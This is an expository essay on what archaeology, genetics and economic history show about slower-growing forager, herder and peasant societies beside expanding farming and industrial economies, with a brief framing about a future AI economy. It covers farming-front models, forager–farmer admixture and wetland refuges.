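# How foragers, herders and peasants fared beside faster-growing economies, and what that suggests about people beside AI economies

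## The societies compared and what counts as surviving

Farming, colonial and industrial economies have repeatedly expanded into or around societies that grew and changed more slowly. "Slower" here describes rates of growth and technical change and does not rank the societies. Archaeology, genetics and economic history together can help show how the slower societies fared and what was associated with their survival or disappearance. Carr (2020), in *Evidence for the persistence of ancient Beothuk and Maritime Archaic mitochondrial DNA*, dates the end of the Beothuk as a society, who foraged on the island of Newfoundland, to the death in 1829 of Shanawdithit, their last known member. Pinotti, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Picuris Pueblo oral history and genomics reveal continuity in US Southwest*, report that Picuris Pueblo, a farming community in New Mexico, fell from about 3,000 people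 on the eve of European arrival to about 300 by 1700 and is a sovereign nation today.

Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in this record because an economy run largely by AI systems might outgrow the human one, much as industry outgrew farming. For example, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), by an economist, describes an era in which software copies of human brains do most of the work, the economy doubles in less than a month, and humans live "comfortably on the margins".

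### Foragers, herders, peasants and their neighbours

Foragers live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. Pastoralists, or herders, live mainly off grazing animals and often move with them. Peasants are small farmers who rely mainly on family labour and eat part of their own crop, unlike commercial growers, who hire workers and sell their harvest.

An agrarian economy depends on crops and livestock, and for most of its history it grew by putting more people on more land. In a colonial economy, the settlers, soldiers and companies of a distant state take over land, labour or trade. An industrial economy runs on machines and fuel and keeps raising what each worker produces. A frontier is the zone where any of these economies meets a society outside it.

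The labels "forager", "herder" and "peasant" don't fit actual people neatly. The inland Sámi of northern Scandinavia were hunter-gatherers, but in 1605 they owned up to about ten reindeer each, which they used for transport and as hunting decoys, according to Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*. Large-scale herding gained ground in northern Norway towards the end of the seventeenth century, and in the Kemi Lappi region of Finland only during the eighteenth and nineteenth. Meanwhile, Finnish peasants were moving north into Kemi Lappi, and by about 1800 their society had absorbed most of the local Sámi everywhere except in Anár (Inari). Peasants were therefore the expanding society in Lapland, although elsewhere they were the slower-growing one.

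Forager societies that had no contact with other peoples before Europeans arrived are rare in the record. *Dorset Pre-Inuit and Beothuk foodways in Newfoundland, ca. AD 500-1829* describes traces of two distinct hunter-gatherer peoples on the island from about 2,100 years ago. In the American Southwest, Athabascan speakers who had migrated from the north, probably around 1500, took up maize, beans and a more settled life. Pinotti and colleagues can model most of the ancestry of these migrants' descendants as Puebloan, which fits the Pueblo loanwords and clan names ethnographers had already noticed. Anthropologists still disagree about how much Kalahari foragers had long depended on neighbouring herders.

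### How much faster

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until 2000) gives the best-known estimates of the difference in speed. It treats the history of world output as a few eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years while foraging dominated and every 909 years under farming, and is heading for a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Over a seventy-year life, an economy would grow by about 0.02 per cent at the foraging rate and about 5.5 per cent at the farming rate.

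The fitted curve only approaches the 6.3-year doubling time. In 2000 the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, a rate that would multiply it by 25 over the same seventy years. A simpler model, which adds the eras together, gives doubling times of 230,000 years for foraging, 860 for farming and 15 for industry. It also includes an awkward extra stage, with a doubling time of 58 years, that seems mainly to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

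The preferred model also describes how an old economy and a new one interact. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new, the total is (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/a). When *a* is 1, the two add up. When *a* is large, the total stays close to whichever is bigger, so the switch is abrupt. When *a* is near zero, the two blend slowly. The fit gives 2.4 for farming after foraging and 0.094 for industry after farming. Hanson reads the first value as substitution, since farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, and the second as complementarity, since better farming freed workers for factories and factory technology flowed back to farms. That difference would matter a great deal to anyone living at a frontier. But the values reflect how abruptly growth in total world output changed, and that change can be gradual even while particular peasants lose everything.

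Nobody measured prehistoric output, so the economic historian Brad DeLong inferred it from population, reasoning that people near subsistence each consume roughly the same amount. Hanson adapted the result into a series of 54 points. For the period before 10,000 BC, the series rests on two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, calls the forager and early farming data "pretty poor".

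Independent evidence from radiocarbon dates suggests that foragers grew much faster than Hanson's estimate of one doubling every 224,000 years. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, by Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, uses 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado to estimate population growth, because more people leave more datable material behind. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foragers there increased by about 0.04 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming, or taking it up, grew at the same long-run rate. Part of the disagreement with Hanson arises because his figure is an average over two million years that include ice ages and earlier kinds of human. Still, the gap in growth between foragers and the first farmers near them may have been far smaller than the 250-fold jump in his model. An average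 over millennia can also hide short bursts of growth, and Zahid and colleagues allow that the arrival of farming could have caused some.

Forager populations sometimes grew quickly. Censuses and field studies show the Agta, Hadza and Ache growing by 1.4 to 2 per cent a year in the twentieth century, and Sámi tax rolls show spells of 1 to 3 per cent centuries earlier. Such rates would turn a hundred people into billions in under two thousand years, so they cannot have lasted that long. In Kemi Lappi, for example, the number of Sámi taxpayers rose quickly and then collapsed between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of hunger and scarce game. When Tallavaara and Jørgensen applied the radiocarbon method to a simulated population that boomed and crashed, the result was a nearly smooth line. They conclude that the archaeological growth rate tracks what the land could feed rather than how fast foragers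 could multiply when food was plentiful.

Even the division into eras is open to argument. One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, an online essay about these models, fitted a single continuously accelerating curve to output since 10,000 BC. Output in 1820 looked oddly high against the curve, which favours sudden jumps, though the commenter thought "the data are so bad" that fancy mathematics might not beat verbal debate. Despite these doubts, the most recent acceleration is clear. World population now grows by about 1 per cent a year, some 25 times the long-run rate that Zahid and colleagues measured, and industrial output has grown faster still.

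Faster growth did not mean better lives, at least until recently. In *WEEK 2*, the reading list for a graduate course, DeLong (2026) notes that people who gave up hunting and gathering for grain became shorter, sicker and more unequal, and that from 5000 BC to AD 1500 better technology mostly produced more people.

### Five outcomes that come apart

A group can survive in at least five senses. Its people may have living descendants. It may keep its land, or enough access to use it. Its members may keep their livelihood, still living from what their grandparents lived from. Its children may go on learning its language. And it may keep self-rule, which means making binding decisions about its own affairs.

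To see how much these can differ, suppose a thousand river fishers meet an expanding economy, and a surveyor compares their situation before it arrived with their situation a century later.

| Outcome | Before | A century later |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,400 descendants |
| Land | 2,000 square kilometres | 40 square kilometres |
| Livelihood | all 200 households fish | 6 of 350 households fish |
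| Language | everyone speaks it | 70 speakers, none under 55 |
| Self-rule | a council allots fishing grounds and settles disputes | a district officer does both |

The population has grown by 40 per cent, but on every other row the society has nearly disappeared. This is roughly what happens in assimilation, when a larger society absorbs the members of a smaller one, so the people survive but their separate society shrinks. The opposite would happen if an epidemic killed half the fishers and the rest kept the river and the council.

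People have disagreed about which kind of survival counts for the Ohlone of the San Francisco Bay Area, whose ancestors occupied about 4.3 million acres. In 1925 the Berkeley anthropologist Alfred Kroeber pronounced the group "extinct so far as all practical purposes are concerned", although Panich (2023) points out that official censuses and maps from the early 1900s showed Ohlone people living there. One Ohlone community, the Muwekma Ohlone Tribe, has about 500 members. It has lost its land and federal recognition, and Smithsonian Magazine reports the argument that Kroeber's verdict contributed to those losses. An opinion piece in The American Conservative defends Kroeber, arguing that he based the verdict on intermarriage with other tribes and with Mexicans and on the loss of old customs. That may well be what Kroeber had in mind, but "extinct" is an odd word for a group whose members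 were answering the census, and it meant settling a question about people and their claims with a judgement about customs.

Picuris stayed where it was and kept its government, but it lost about nine-tenths of its people and later much of its access to sacred and traditional land. Outsiders banned its rituals and placed its children in boarding schools, which broke the transmission of knowledge between generations.

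### What the records can show

Historians know most about groups that lasted long enough to be recorded, and studying only those groups produces survivorship bias. Suppose that ten bands meet settlers, seven die out before anyone records them, and three recover. A study of the recorded bands would find that all of them recovered, when only three of the original ten did. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) has this problem because it uses censuses of 238 surviving societies in Brazil, where about three-quarters of the known societies had already died out. Kroeber made the opposite mistake when he treated a surviving group as extinct.

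Genomes can partly correct both errors, because they carry traces of people who were never counted. Carr compared mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child, from Beothuk remains and living people. The sequence of Nonosabasut, Shanawdithit's uncle, is identical to that of a living Ojibwe. The sequence of Demasduit, his wife, differs by a single letter from that of a living person who had traced the maternal line back five generations and found no Native American in it. So two Beothuk lineages probably continue, possibly in people who don't know it, though no known family has a documented descent from the Beothuk. Foss reports in *'Still in existence'* that the Miawpukek First Nation, a Mi'kmaq community in Newfoundland, initiated the project.

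The method can also miss a descendant. Santu Toney, born around 1835, had a Mi'kmaq mother and a father who may have been Beothuk. Toney's maternal DNA would therefore be Mi'kmaq, and testing it would reveal no Beothuk ancestry in Toney or Toney's children. On a larger scale, *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* (Tavares, Llamas and Bisso-Machado, 2026) cites work on southern Brazil and Uruguay which found that present-day Native groups retain less than 5 per cent of the diversity in maternal DNA that existed before contact, while their neighbours of mixed ancestry carry maternal lineages that those groups have lost.

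Whole genomes give better evidence, within limits. Severson, Byrd and colleagues (2022), in *Ancient and modern genomics of the Ohlone Indigenous population of California*, sequenced 12 ancient people from two sites near San Francisco Bay and eight living members of the Muwekma Ohlone. They found shared ancestry reaching back about two thousand years, despite the missions and a lot of later mixture. They add that this does not formally prove descent from those particular individuals, since genetically similar neighbours would leave the same signal. Genomes also bear only on the first row of the table, and cannot show who holds the land or what language the children speak.

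Censuses count people directly but sort them into the state's categories. In Santa Clara County the federal census listed 157 "Indians" in 1860 and 12 in 1870. Native people were being killed in California in those years, so some of the missing had surely died or fled. Others had good reason not to tell the census-taker they were Indian, and Panich quotes the saying "Better to be a hated Mexican than a dead Indian". The Sámi tax rolls have a similar weakness. They begin in the 1550s, which is very early for any forager population, but they count only adult men who owed tax, and no rolls survive for 1621 to 1637, when private traders had taken over the collecting.

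Ethnography, the description of a society by someone who has lived among its members or interviewed them, is the richest source on livelihood, language and self-rule. But it usually records a single moment, as seen by an outsider with a theory about what a proper forager or a proper Ohlone should look like. Land records such as treaties, deeds and surveys can often show the year in which a group lost territory. But the side that gained the land generally wrote them, and they may omit land that a group hunted or grazed without a deed.

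## How farmers spread through forager lands

Farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean began moving into Europe about 8,600 years ago, and over roughly the next three thousand years farming replaced foraging across most of the continent. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farming spread by demic diffusion, in which farmers have children and move outwards, or by cultural diffusion, in which neighbours adopt it. The difference mattered enormously to the foragers, because those who took up farming lost a livelihood but survived as a people, perhaps keeping their land and language, while those who were surrounded by growing numbers of farmers were replaced by another population.

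### Births, crowding and short moves

A few farming families might settle at the edge of a forest sparsely used by foragers. With plenty of land, their numbers would roughly double each generation, then grow more slowly as the good soil filled up and the population approached the most the land could feed. Meanwhile, some of their grown children would move a few tens of kilometres away to start farms. Those who moved back into settled areas would find crowded land and add little to the population, but those who moved ahead would find open land, where numbers would double again. Over many generations, the edge of the farmland would advance at a steady speed, even if every family chose its direction at random and nobody intended to expand.

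Biologists and mathematicians worked out the speed of such a front in 1937, and the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza applied the result to early farming in the 1970s. Fort (2025), in *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions*, gives the basic formula:

*v* = 2√(*rD*)

*r* is the yearly growth rate of a population with plenty of room, and *D* measures how far people spread. *D* equals the average squared distance between the homes of parents and their children, divided by four times the length of a generation. Because of the square root, quadrupling the growth rate only doubles the front's speed. The formula does not include the ceiling on population, because the speed depends on the few people at the leading edge and not on how densely farmers later fill the land behind them.

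The formula allows people to move at any moment, but children stay with their parents for years before they leave. Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, corrected for a delay of one generation, *T*:

*v* = 2√(*rD*) / (1 + *rT*/2)

The growth rate, *r* = 0.032 a year, came from two populations that had settled empty land. Records of Ethiopian shifting farmers and Aboriginal Australians gave an average squared move of 1,544 km² per generation, or a typical move of about 39 kilometres. With a generation of 25 years, *D* is 1,544/(4 × 25), or 15.4 km² a year. The uncorrected speed is then 2√(0.032 × 15.4) = 1.4 kilometres a year. Correcting for the delay divides this by 1.4, giving 1.0 kilometre a year.

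That matches the archaeology well. In 1971, Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza plotted the dates of 53 early farming sites against their distance from Jericho and found an average advance of 1.0 kilometre a year. The predicted speed varies little within the ranges that Fort and Méndez give for growth and mobility. Setting both to their lowest values gives 0.86 kilometres a year, and setting both to their highest gives 1.14. At one kilometre a year, farming would take about two generations to cross a band's hunting range 50 kilometres wide.

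A growth rate of 3.2 per cent is eighty times the long-run average that Zahid and colleagues measured, but pioneers keep it up for only a few generations in each new place. Farmers had the advantage because they could fill new land quickly and settle it more densely. Fort cites an estimate that farming could support up to a hundred times as many people per square kilometre as foraging.

Higher fertility probably helped farmers fill the land. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a comparison of 200 ancient cemeteries which suggests that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 with the shift to farming. This evidence is indirect because the birth estimates are based on the proportion of young skeletons.

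The Agta of northeastern Luzon in the Philippines fish with spears, hunt and gather, and to varying degrees also grow crops, trade and work for wages. According to *Demography of grandmothering*, mothers in settled camps, who cultivate more, have 7.7 children on average, while mobile mothers, who forage more, have 6.6. If children survived equally well in both kinds of camp, the settled group would grow about 17 per cent relative to the mobile one each generation, and its relative size would more than quadruple in ten generations. That assumption is doubtful. More than a third of Agta children die before the age of 15, and settled life can spread disease, so extra deaths could cancel part of the gain.

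### When two populations share the land

The basic formula leaves the foragers out. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, bring them in with a pair of equations adapted from ecology. With *H* for the number of foragers and *F* for the number of farmers, the yearly changes are:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH*(1 − *H*/*K*) − *pHF*

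d*F*/d*t* = *bF*(1 − *F*/*L*) − *qHF* + *cpHF*

When there is plenty of room, the forager population grows at a rate *a* and the farmer population at a rate *b*, which includes farmers arriving from elsewhere. The region could support at most *K* foragers or *L* farmers if either group had it alone. Foragers lose people through contact with farmers at a rate *p*, and farmers lose people through contact with foragers at a rate *q*. The share of these lost foragers who become farmers is *c*.

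Which group lasts depends on whether a few of its members could multiply in a region that the other group has already filled. A few foragers among *L* farmers grow at the rate *a* − *pL*, so they dwindle if *pL* is larger than *a*. A few farmers among *K* foragers grow at the rate *b* − *qK* + *cpK*. Since each small group can either grow or dwindle, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Foragers can grow among farmers | Foragers dwindle among farmers |
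|---|---|---|
| **Farmers can grow among foragers** | Both last | Only farmers last |
| **Farmers dwindle among foragers** | Only foragers last | Depends on starting numbers |

The product *pL* explains how foragers could disappear without much hostility. Even if each farmer does them very little harm, enough farmers will cause losses faster than the foragers can replace them. But foragers who recover quickly can live beside farmers indefinitely. When Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues set forager growth at 1.5 per cent a year and farmer growth at 2 per cent, both groups survived as long as *p* stayed below about 0.01 and *q* below about 0.02, on the model's scale. With a higher *p*, only the farmers remained.

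They then fitted the equations to radiocarbon dates from three regions of similar size. On average, foragers disappeared 341 years after modelled contact began in eastern Iberia, 523 years after it began on the Japanese island of Kyushu and 735 years after it began in Denmark. The Danish figure is the least certain, because foragers were still there at the end of the modelled period in 55 per cent of the runs that fitted the dates. The study considered only cases in which farmers survive in the long run, so its results show how long replacement took but not how likely it was. And *p* covers every way farmers could cause foragers to vanish from a region, including killing, disease, the loss of hunting grounds and foragers moving away.

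Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated farmers spreading from Anatolia along the Danube into central Europe and compared the results with the genomes of 67 ancient people. In the simulations that best fit the genomes, the farmers' effective population, roughly the number of people who have children, was about five times the foragers', with a likely range of three to seven. The two groups in these simulations competed for only about a fifth of their resources.

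Together these two numbers imply that the foragers declined slowly. Five times as many farmers, each putting a fifth as much pressure on the foragers as another forager would, use up almost everything the foragers need. That puts the foragers almost exactly at the threshold between surviving and dying out, where decline can take many centuries. However, the method favoured this result. Tsoupas and colleagues discarded runs in which foragers vanished too early or too late to fit the dated skeletons. The ranges they allowed for the two populations were also centred on a ratio of five to one from the start, and the genome data barely changed that ratio.

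### Few converts, few marriages

If many foragers had joined the farmers, their descendants should make up much of the later population. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, used this reasoning to estimate how many did. They simulated individual farmers and foragers who moved, competed, had children and died on a map of Europe. Foragers could learn to farm, or their children could become farmers through a farming parent. They then adjusted the rates until farmer ancestry declined with distance from Anatolia as it does in the genomes of 618 ancient Europeans.

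If all of farmers' forager ancestry came from foragers who learned to farm, about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. If it all came from mating, fewer than 3 per cent of matings were between farmers and foragers. Both figures are upper limits, because both processes probably happened. At these rates, converts sped up the farming front by only about 0.5 per cent, so farming spread through Europe overwhelmingly through the movement of farming families.

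Even rates this low can leave a lot of forager ancestry, because the mixing takes place at the front. When a forager joins the farmers there, their children help settle the next stretch of land, where the population doubles every generation. Tsoupas and colleagues cite simulations in which 5 per cent mixing at each stage left the farming population with about half its ancestry from foragers. LaPolice and colleagues found that conversion at only three times their estimated rate would have left farmer ancestry below half across most of the simulated land, without making the front move faster.

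This makes it risky to infer how farming spread directly from ancestry. Within southwest Asia, for example, farming spread with little change in ancestry, and geneticists took that as a sign that ideas had travelled rather than people. LaPolice and colleagues show that growing, migrating families could leave the same pattern if a modest number of locals joined them at each step. Foragers in the region could also become the expanding side. In central Anatolia, local foragers took up farming, and their farming way of life later spread into Europe.

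Mixing in Europe also seems to have increased over time. Tsoupas and colleagues compared six scenarios and gave a 77 per cent probability to one in which mixing starts at zero when farmers reach a place and then rises. In that scenario, it rises to around 5 per cent over about 1,750 years, with a range of 50 to 3,400 years. LaPolice and colleagues used different genomes and a different model, and also got higher conversion rates when they fitted the model to later people's genomes, about 0.13 per cent a year from the Late Neolithic compared with 0.07 per cent from the Early Neolithic. Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the first farmers kept to land that suited their crops, away from most foragers, and that closer ties came later.

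Local figures vary a good deal from the averages. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* puts the Anatolian farmers' share of ancestry at about 40 to 98 per cent, depending on the group. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports 9 to 20 per cent local forager ancestry in early farming-era people from Romania, and 9 to 97 per cent in those from Poland. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* finds people of unmixed forager descent as late as 4300 BC, and mixing that continued for many centuries afterwards. At Lepenski Vir, a rich fishing site on the Danube, some of the incoming farmers seem to have taken up fishing.

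### Where the front slowed

Europe's inland front did not keep up its one kilometre a year. Along a corridor from the Balkans to northern Germany, Fort reports, it slowed from about 1.6 kilometres a year to almost nothing over 1,200 kilometres. Isern, Fort and Vander Linden (2012), in *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions*, measured the slowdown from 902 early farming sites and linked it to the dense forager populations of the north, who were already using the space. A simple change to the formula captures the idea:

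*v* = 2√(*rD*(1 − *m*))

In this version, *m* is the local density of foragers as a fraction of the highest density along the route. Where *m* reaches three-quarters, the front moves at half speed. Fort notes that the curve fits the measured speeds well without being tuned to them, since the forager densities come from archaeological sites. The fit is impressive, but less so at the northern end, because the formula gives a speed of zero wherever foragers are densest and so was bound to predict a halt there. The real test is how well it fits the gradual slowdown along the way.

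Climate is the main rival explanation. Crops from southwest Asia did poorly in the cold, wet north, which could have slowed the farmers even if no foragers had lived there. Fort objects that farmers starting new settlements dropped the crops that failed, and adds that no climate model has yet reproduced the slowdown. Both causes may well have slowed the farmers, but they are hard to separate because growing seasons became shorter and foragers more numerous along the same route.

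The northern foragers' high population density seems to have delayed the spread of farmers for a long time. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues describe a farming frontier that stayed south of Denmark for more than a thousand years from about 5200 BC. Foragers and farmers dealt with each other across it for centuries. After about 4000 BC, farmers spread as far as central Sweden within a few centuries, and ancient DNA indicates that they came as migrants. The long delay did not turn most of the foragers into farmers, although their descendants fared better in some wetlands, notably around the Rhine and Meuse.

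### Faster fronts and the Bantu expansion

Europe dominates this subject because it has by far the most radiocarbon dates and ancient genomes. Fort reviewed twenty expansions of farming or herding around the world and found that most of the inland ones also averaged about one kilometre a year. For several of them, Fort also estimated the cultural effect, the share of the front's speed that came from foragers joining in, by comparing the measured speed with the speed that farming or herding families would have reached alone.

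| Expansion | Speed (km a year) | Cultural effect, estimated from speed |
|---|---|---|
| Farming into Europe | 0.9–1.3 | 0–48% |
| Rice farming in East Asia | 0.7–1.3 | 0–42% |
| Bantu farmers, eastwards | 0.5–1.5 | 0–37% |
| Bantu farmers, southwards | 1.3–2.5 | 8–47% |
| Khoekhoe herders, southwestern Africa | 1.2–3.6 | 3–68% |
| Farming along the western Mediterranean | 7.5–10.6 | 0–21% |

Farmers who spoke Bantu languages began spreading from the borderlands of Nigeria and Cameroon some 5,000 years ago and eventually replaced foraging with farming across much of Africa south of the equator. From the Great Lakes they moved south about twice as fast as east. One explanation is that they took in local people on the way, and both genetic data and borrowed words for herding support it. Another is that families preferred to move onwards rather than sideways or back, which can speed up the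 spread of farming even if no local people join them.

We can't tell from the speeds alone which of these explanations is right. In Europe, the speed is consistent with a cultural effect of up to 48 per cent, but ancient DNA narrows the range to between 0.5 and about 2 per cent. Fort knows of no other farming expansion with enough ancient DNA for the same calculation. It is therefore still unclear whether many more foragers joined the southern Bantu expansion than the European one, or only a few more.

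Foragers were probably more likely to adopt a new livelihood if it was easy to learn. Farming takes years to master and changes nearly everything about how people live, so adults seldom switch to it and it spreads mostly from parents to children. Herding may be easier to learn, which could explain why the Khoekhoe expansion is the only one in the table where most of the speed might have come from foragers taking up the new livelihood. DNA from herders who lived in the Sahara about 7,000 years ago also suggests that locals there adopted herding. Pottery is easier still, and it passed between forager groups in eastern Europe at 6 to 10 kilometres a year, far faster than any inland farming front.

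### What ancestry can show about violence

Ordinary population growth can cause a large change in ancestry without a massacre. Suppose a valley has 900 foragers and 100 farmers, with no killing or intermarriage. If the number of foragers stays level and the number of farmers grows by 2 per cent a year, there will be about 5,250 farmers after two centuries. Their share of the valley's ancestry will have risen from 10 to 85 per cent.

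Mixed ancestry doesn't prove peace either, because raiders who kill a band's men and carry off its women leave children of mixed descent, just as friendly marriages do. Comparing DNA inherited from mothers with DNA inherited from fathers can show whether mostly women or mostly men joined the farmers, but not whether they joined willingly. LaPolice and colleagues likewise note that "learning" in their model could mean that foragers chose to farm or that they had to because they had lost their hunting grounds.

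Direct evidence of violence has to come from skeletons, weapons and abandoned villages. The first farming culture of central Europe, the Linearbandkeramik, went through a crisis around 7,000 years ago that left massacre sites, mass graves and many deserted settlements. These graves do not show that foragers took part in the killing. But Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the fall in the farming population may have helped forager ancestry to rise afterwards. If so, forager ancestry recovered partly because there were fewer farmers, as well as because the two groups formed closer ties.

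## Places the newcomers could not use

In northern Europe, dense forager populations seem to have slowed the first farmers. Some foragers lasted much longer because they lived on land that farmers could do little with. Such land is a refuge, a place that protects a group because the expanding economy cannot use or reach it.

### How a refuge works

People who fish, hunt and gather can eat well all year on a floodplain where crops may rot. The equations for foragers and farmers sharing a region show how much such land can help the foragers. Suppose a small forager population with plenty of room grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and each farmer in the region reduces it by 0.001 per cent a year. On good soil that feeds 5,000 farmers, the foragers would lose 5 per cent a year and die out. In a marsh that feeds only 500 farmers, they would lose 0.5 per cent a year, which their growth would easily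 replace.

The residents must also be able to get enough to live on in their own way. A waterless plain keeps farmers out, but it also supports few foragers, and a band of thirty can die out after a couple of bad years even if outsiders leave it alone.

Goods, ideas and spouses can still cross the border, as long as settlers don't follow in large numbers. A small group needs some of this contact, at least to find marriage partners who aren't close relatives. But the contact is also risky, because newcomers who trade and marry across the border can learn how to live on the other side.

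### Three thousand years in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands

The lowlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse are an unusually well-documented refuge. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) analyses the genomes of 112 people who lived between 8500 and 1700 BC in what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Linearbandkeramik farmers reached the south of this region around 5500 BC and settled on the fertile loess soils there. People further north lived on dunes and high river banks in a landscape of peat bogs, river channels and coast. They gradually took up some farming but relied mostly on hunting, fishing and gathering. More intensive farming appeared only around 3000 BC, along with the ard, a simple plough.

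The arrival of farming cut forager ancestry to below 30 per cent in most of central and western Europe. Among the ten earliest people from the farming era in the wetlands, who lived between 4400 and 3800 BC, a mother and daughter had only forager ancestry, four had between 60 and 84 per cent, and four had between 37 and 45 per cent. The share then settled at about 40 to 50 per cent for some 1,500 years. Forager ancestry stayed high there about three thousand years longer than in most of Europe.

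The farmer ancestry came mainly from women. Olalde and colleagues could classify the Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, of 43 men from the earlier farming period, and all were of types common among Europe's earlier foragers. But 50 of 71 maternal lineages probably came from farmers. The wetland people also had more farmer ancestry on the X chromosome than on their other chromosomes, as expected if farmer women joined their communities, because women carry two X chromosomes and men only one. Forager communities most likely took in women from farming communities, whether or not the women came willingly. In Leiden University's *DNA study reveals remarkable stability in prehistoric Low Countries populations*, the archaeologist Quentin Bourgeois, who worked on the study, suggests that these women brought knowledge of farming with them.

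Olalde and colleagues attribute the long survival to the landscape, which did not suit the full Linearbandkeramik way of farming. Bourgeois's colleague Harry Fokkens adds that the delta offered game, fish, fruits and seeds in one place, and that ideas could travel along its waterways without whole populations moving. An earlier version of the study, *Long-term hunter-gatherer continuity in the Rhine-Meuse region*, called the result a "persistent but permeable boundary".

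This explanation fits the evidence well, but wetland can't be the whole explanation. People buried in caves as far upriver as the Belgian Ardennes also had high forager ancestry. Olalde and colleagues suggest that communities along the rivers had closer ties to one another than to farmers who lived nearer. The marshes also didn't keep everyone out. Three people from Tiel, in the Dutch river area, had only about 20 per cent forager ancestry and had probably come from farming communities to the southeast.

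The wetland population also outlasted a second great migration. After 3000 BC, people with ancestry from the eastern European steppe spread across much of the continent, along with a style of pottery called Corded Ware. Wetland villagers adopted the pottery but not the burials that usually went with it. Of the three people sampled from these villages, one had no steppe ancestry, and the other two got only 12 to 16 per cent of their ancestry from Corded Ware groups. This small sample suggests that the pottery spread into the wetlands much more readily than the people who made it elsewhere. Farther north, *Parallel worlds and mixed economies* finds that foragers in the northeast Baltic lived beside Corded Ware farmers for nearly a thousand years, with no sign of farmed food in their pots or bones.

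This ended after about 2500 BC, when a new culture that archaeologists call Bell Beaker appeared. Local wetland and river communities contributed only 13 to 18 per cent of the ancestry of 13 people from Bell Beaker sites in the region. The rest came from people related to the Corded Ware migrants, and this time both men and women had moved in. Several centuries may separate these 13 people from the last villagers sampled before them, so the change may have been gradual.

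Olalde and colleagues do not know what set off the movement. They note that the Bell Beaker people, who mainly farmed but also hunted, settled the same kinds of river banks and dunes as earlier residents. The newcomers had either come from a similar landscape or learned from the locals how to use this one. Either way, they knew how to live on the land, so it could no longer protect its earlier residents as it had.

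The mixed population then spread to Britain, where it replaced 90 to 100 per cent of the existing farmers' ancestry. By the Early Bronze Age, at most 8 per cent of British ancestry, and possibly none, came from those farmers. Because they had cremated their dead, almost no DNA survives from their last generations, and nobody knows whether they vanished quickly or lived beside the newcomers for a long time. The wetland foragers' society is also gone, but they have descendants on both sides of the North Sea.

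### Do foragers survive only on poor land?

In 2007, Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe found no statistically significant difference in productivity between foragers' land and other societies' land, although anthropologists have often assumed that the foragers they met lived on poor land because farmers had taken the rest. The study used a standard sample of 186 societies, 36 of them foragers, and satellite estimates of how much carbon plants add each year beyond what they need to maintain themselves. The average was 600 grams per square metre for foragers' land and 737 for everyone else's. Porter and Marlowe attributed the gap mainly to foragers in the far north, where farming is impossible (quoted in *Living on edge*, a 2006 post about the then unpublished study on the blog Very Remote Period Indeed). In warm climates, foragers had slightly more productive land than farmers.

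The overall gap is 19 per cent, and a sample of 36 societies on such varied land is too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 in *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, using 15 years of satellite data instead of five and correcting the locations of 28 societies. They too found no significant difference between foragers and farmers, while herders had the least productive land. They suggest that a few famous peoples have made foragers' land seem less productive than it generally is. For example, the !Kung of the Kalahari live on land about a third as productive as their model predicts for foragers at that latitude.

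Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, used a larger collection of 1,188 societies and found the opposite, that foragers lived on significantly less productive land. They counted a society as foraging if it depended on agriculture for less than 16 per cent of its living, compared with 10 per cent in the earlier studies. But the agriculture variable they describe is separate from the one for herding, so their foragers may include some herders. Since herders tend to live on the least productive land, that could account for part of the difference.

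All three studies have survivorship bias. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the sample has few societies from the great river valleys, such as the Nile, Ganges, Yangtze and Mississippi, because industrial societies have long occupied them. The tests therefore give some evidence about the land that recorded foragers kept, but very little about what foragers as a whole lost.

Plant growth is also a crude measure of how useful land is to people, because a rainforest produces an enormous amount of wood and leaves that nobody can eat. Medupe and colleagues doubt that the measure can settle the question, even though their result supports the poor-land view. In another comparison, they found that foragers and intensive farmers, who keep permanent fields under crops, lived on land of about equal productivity. They suggest this is because the farmers usually had a river. The Pokomo of Kenya,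 for example, irrigate the banks of the Tana River in near-desert, where people without river water could grow very little.

Very wet land can keep farmers out too. Only four of the societies farmed intensively above a certain level of rainfall, and all four were in highlands, where water drains away. In the central African rainforest, the Mbuti forage beside people who garden and keep goats but cannot raise cattle, partly because of the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among livestock. Medupe and colleagues also report that when Indonesia's government moved people from its crowded inner islands to the forested outer ones, farming failed because of wild pigs, rodents, insects, weeds and waterlogged fields.

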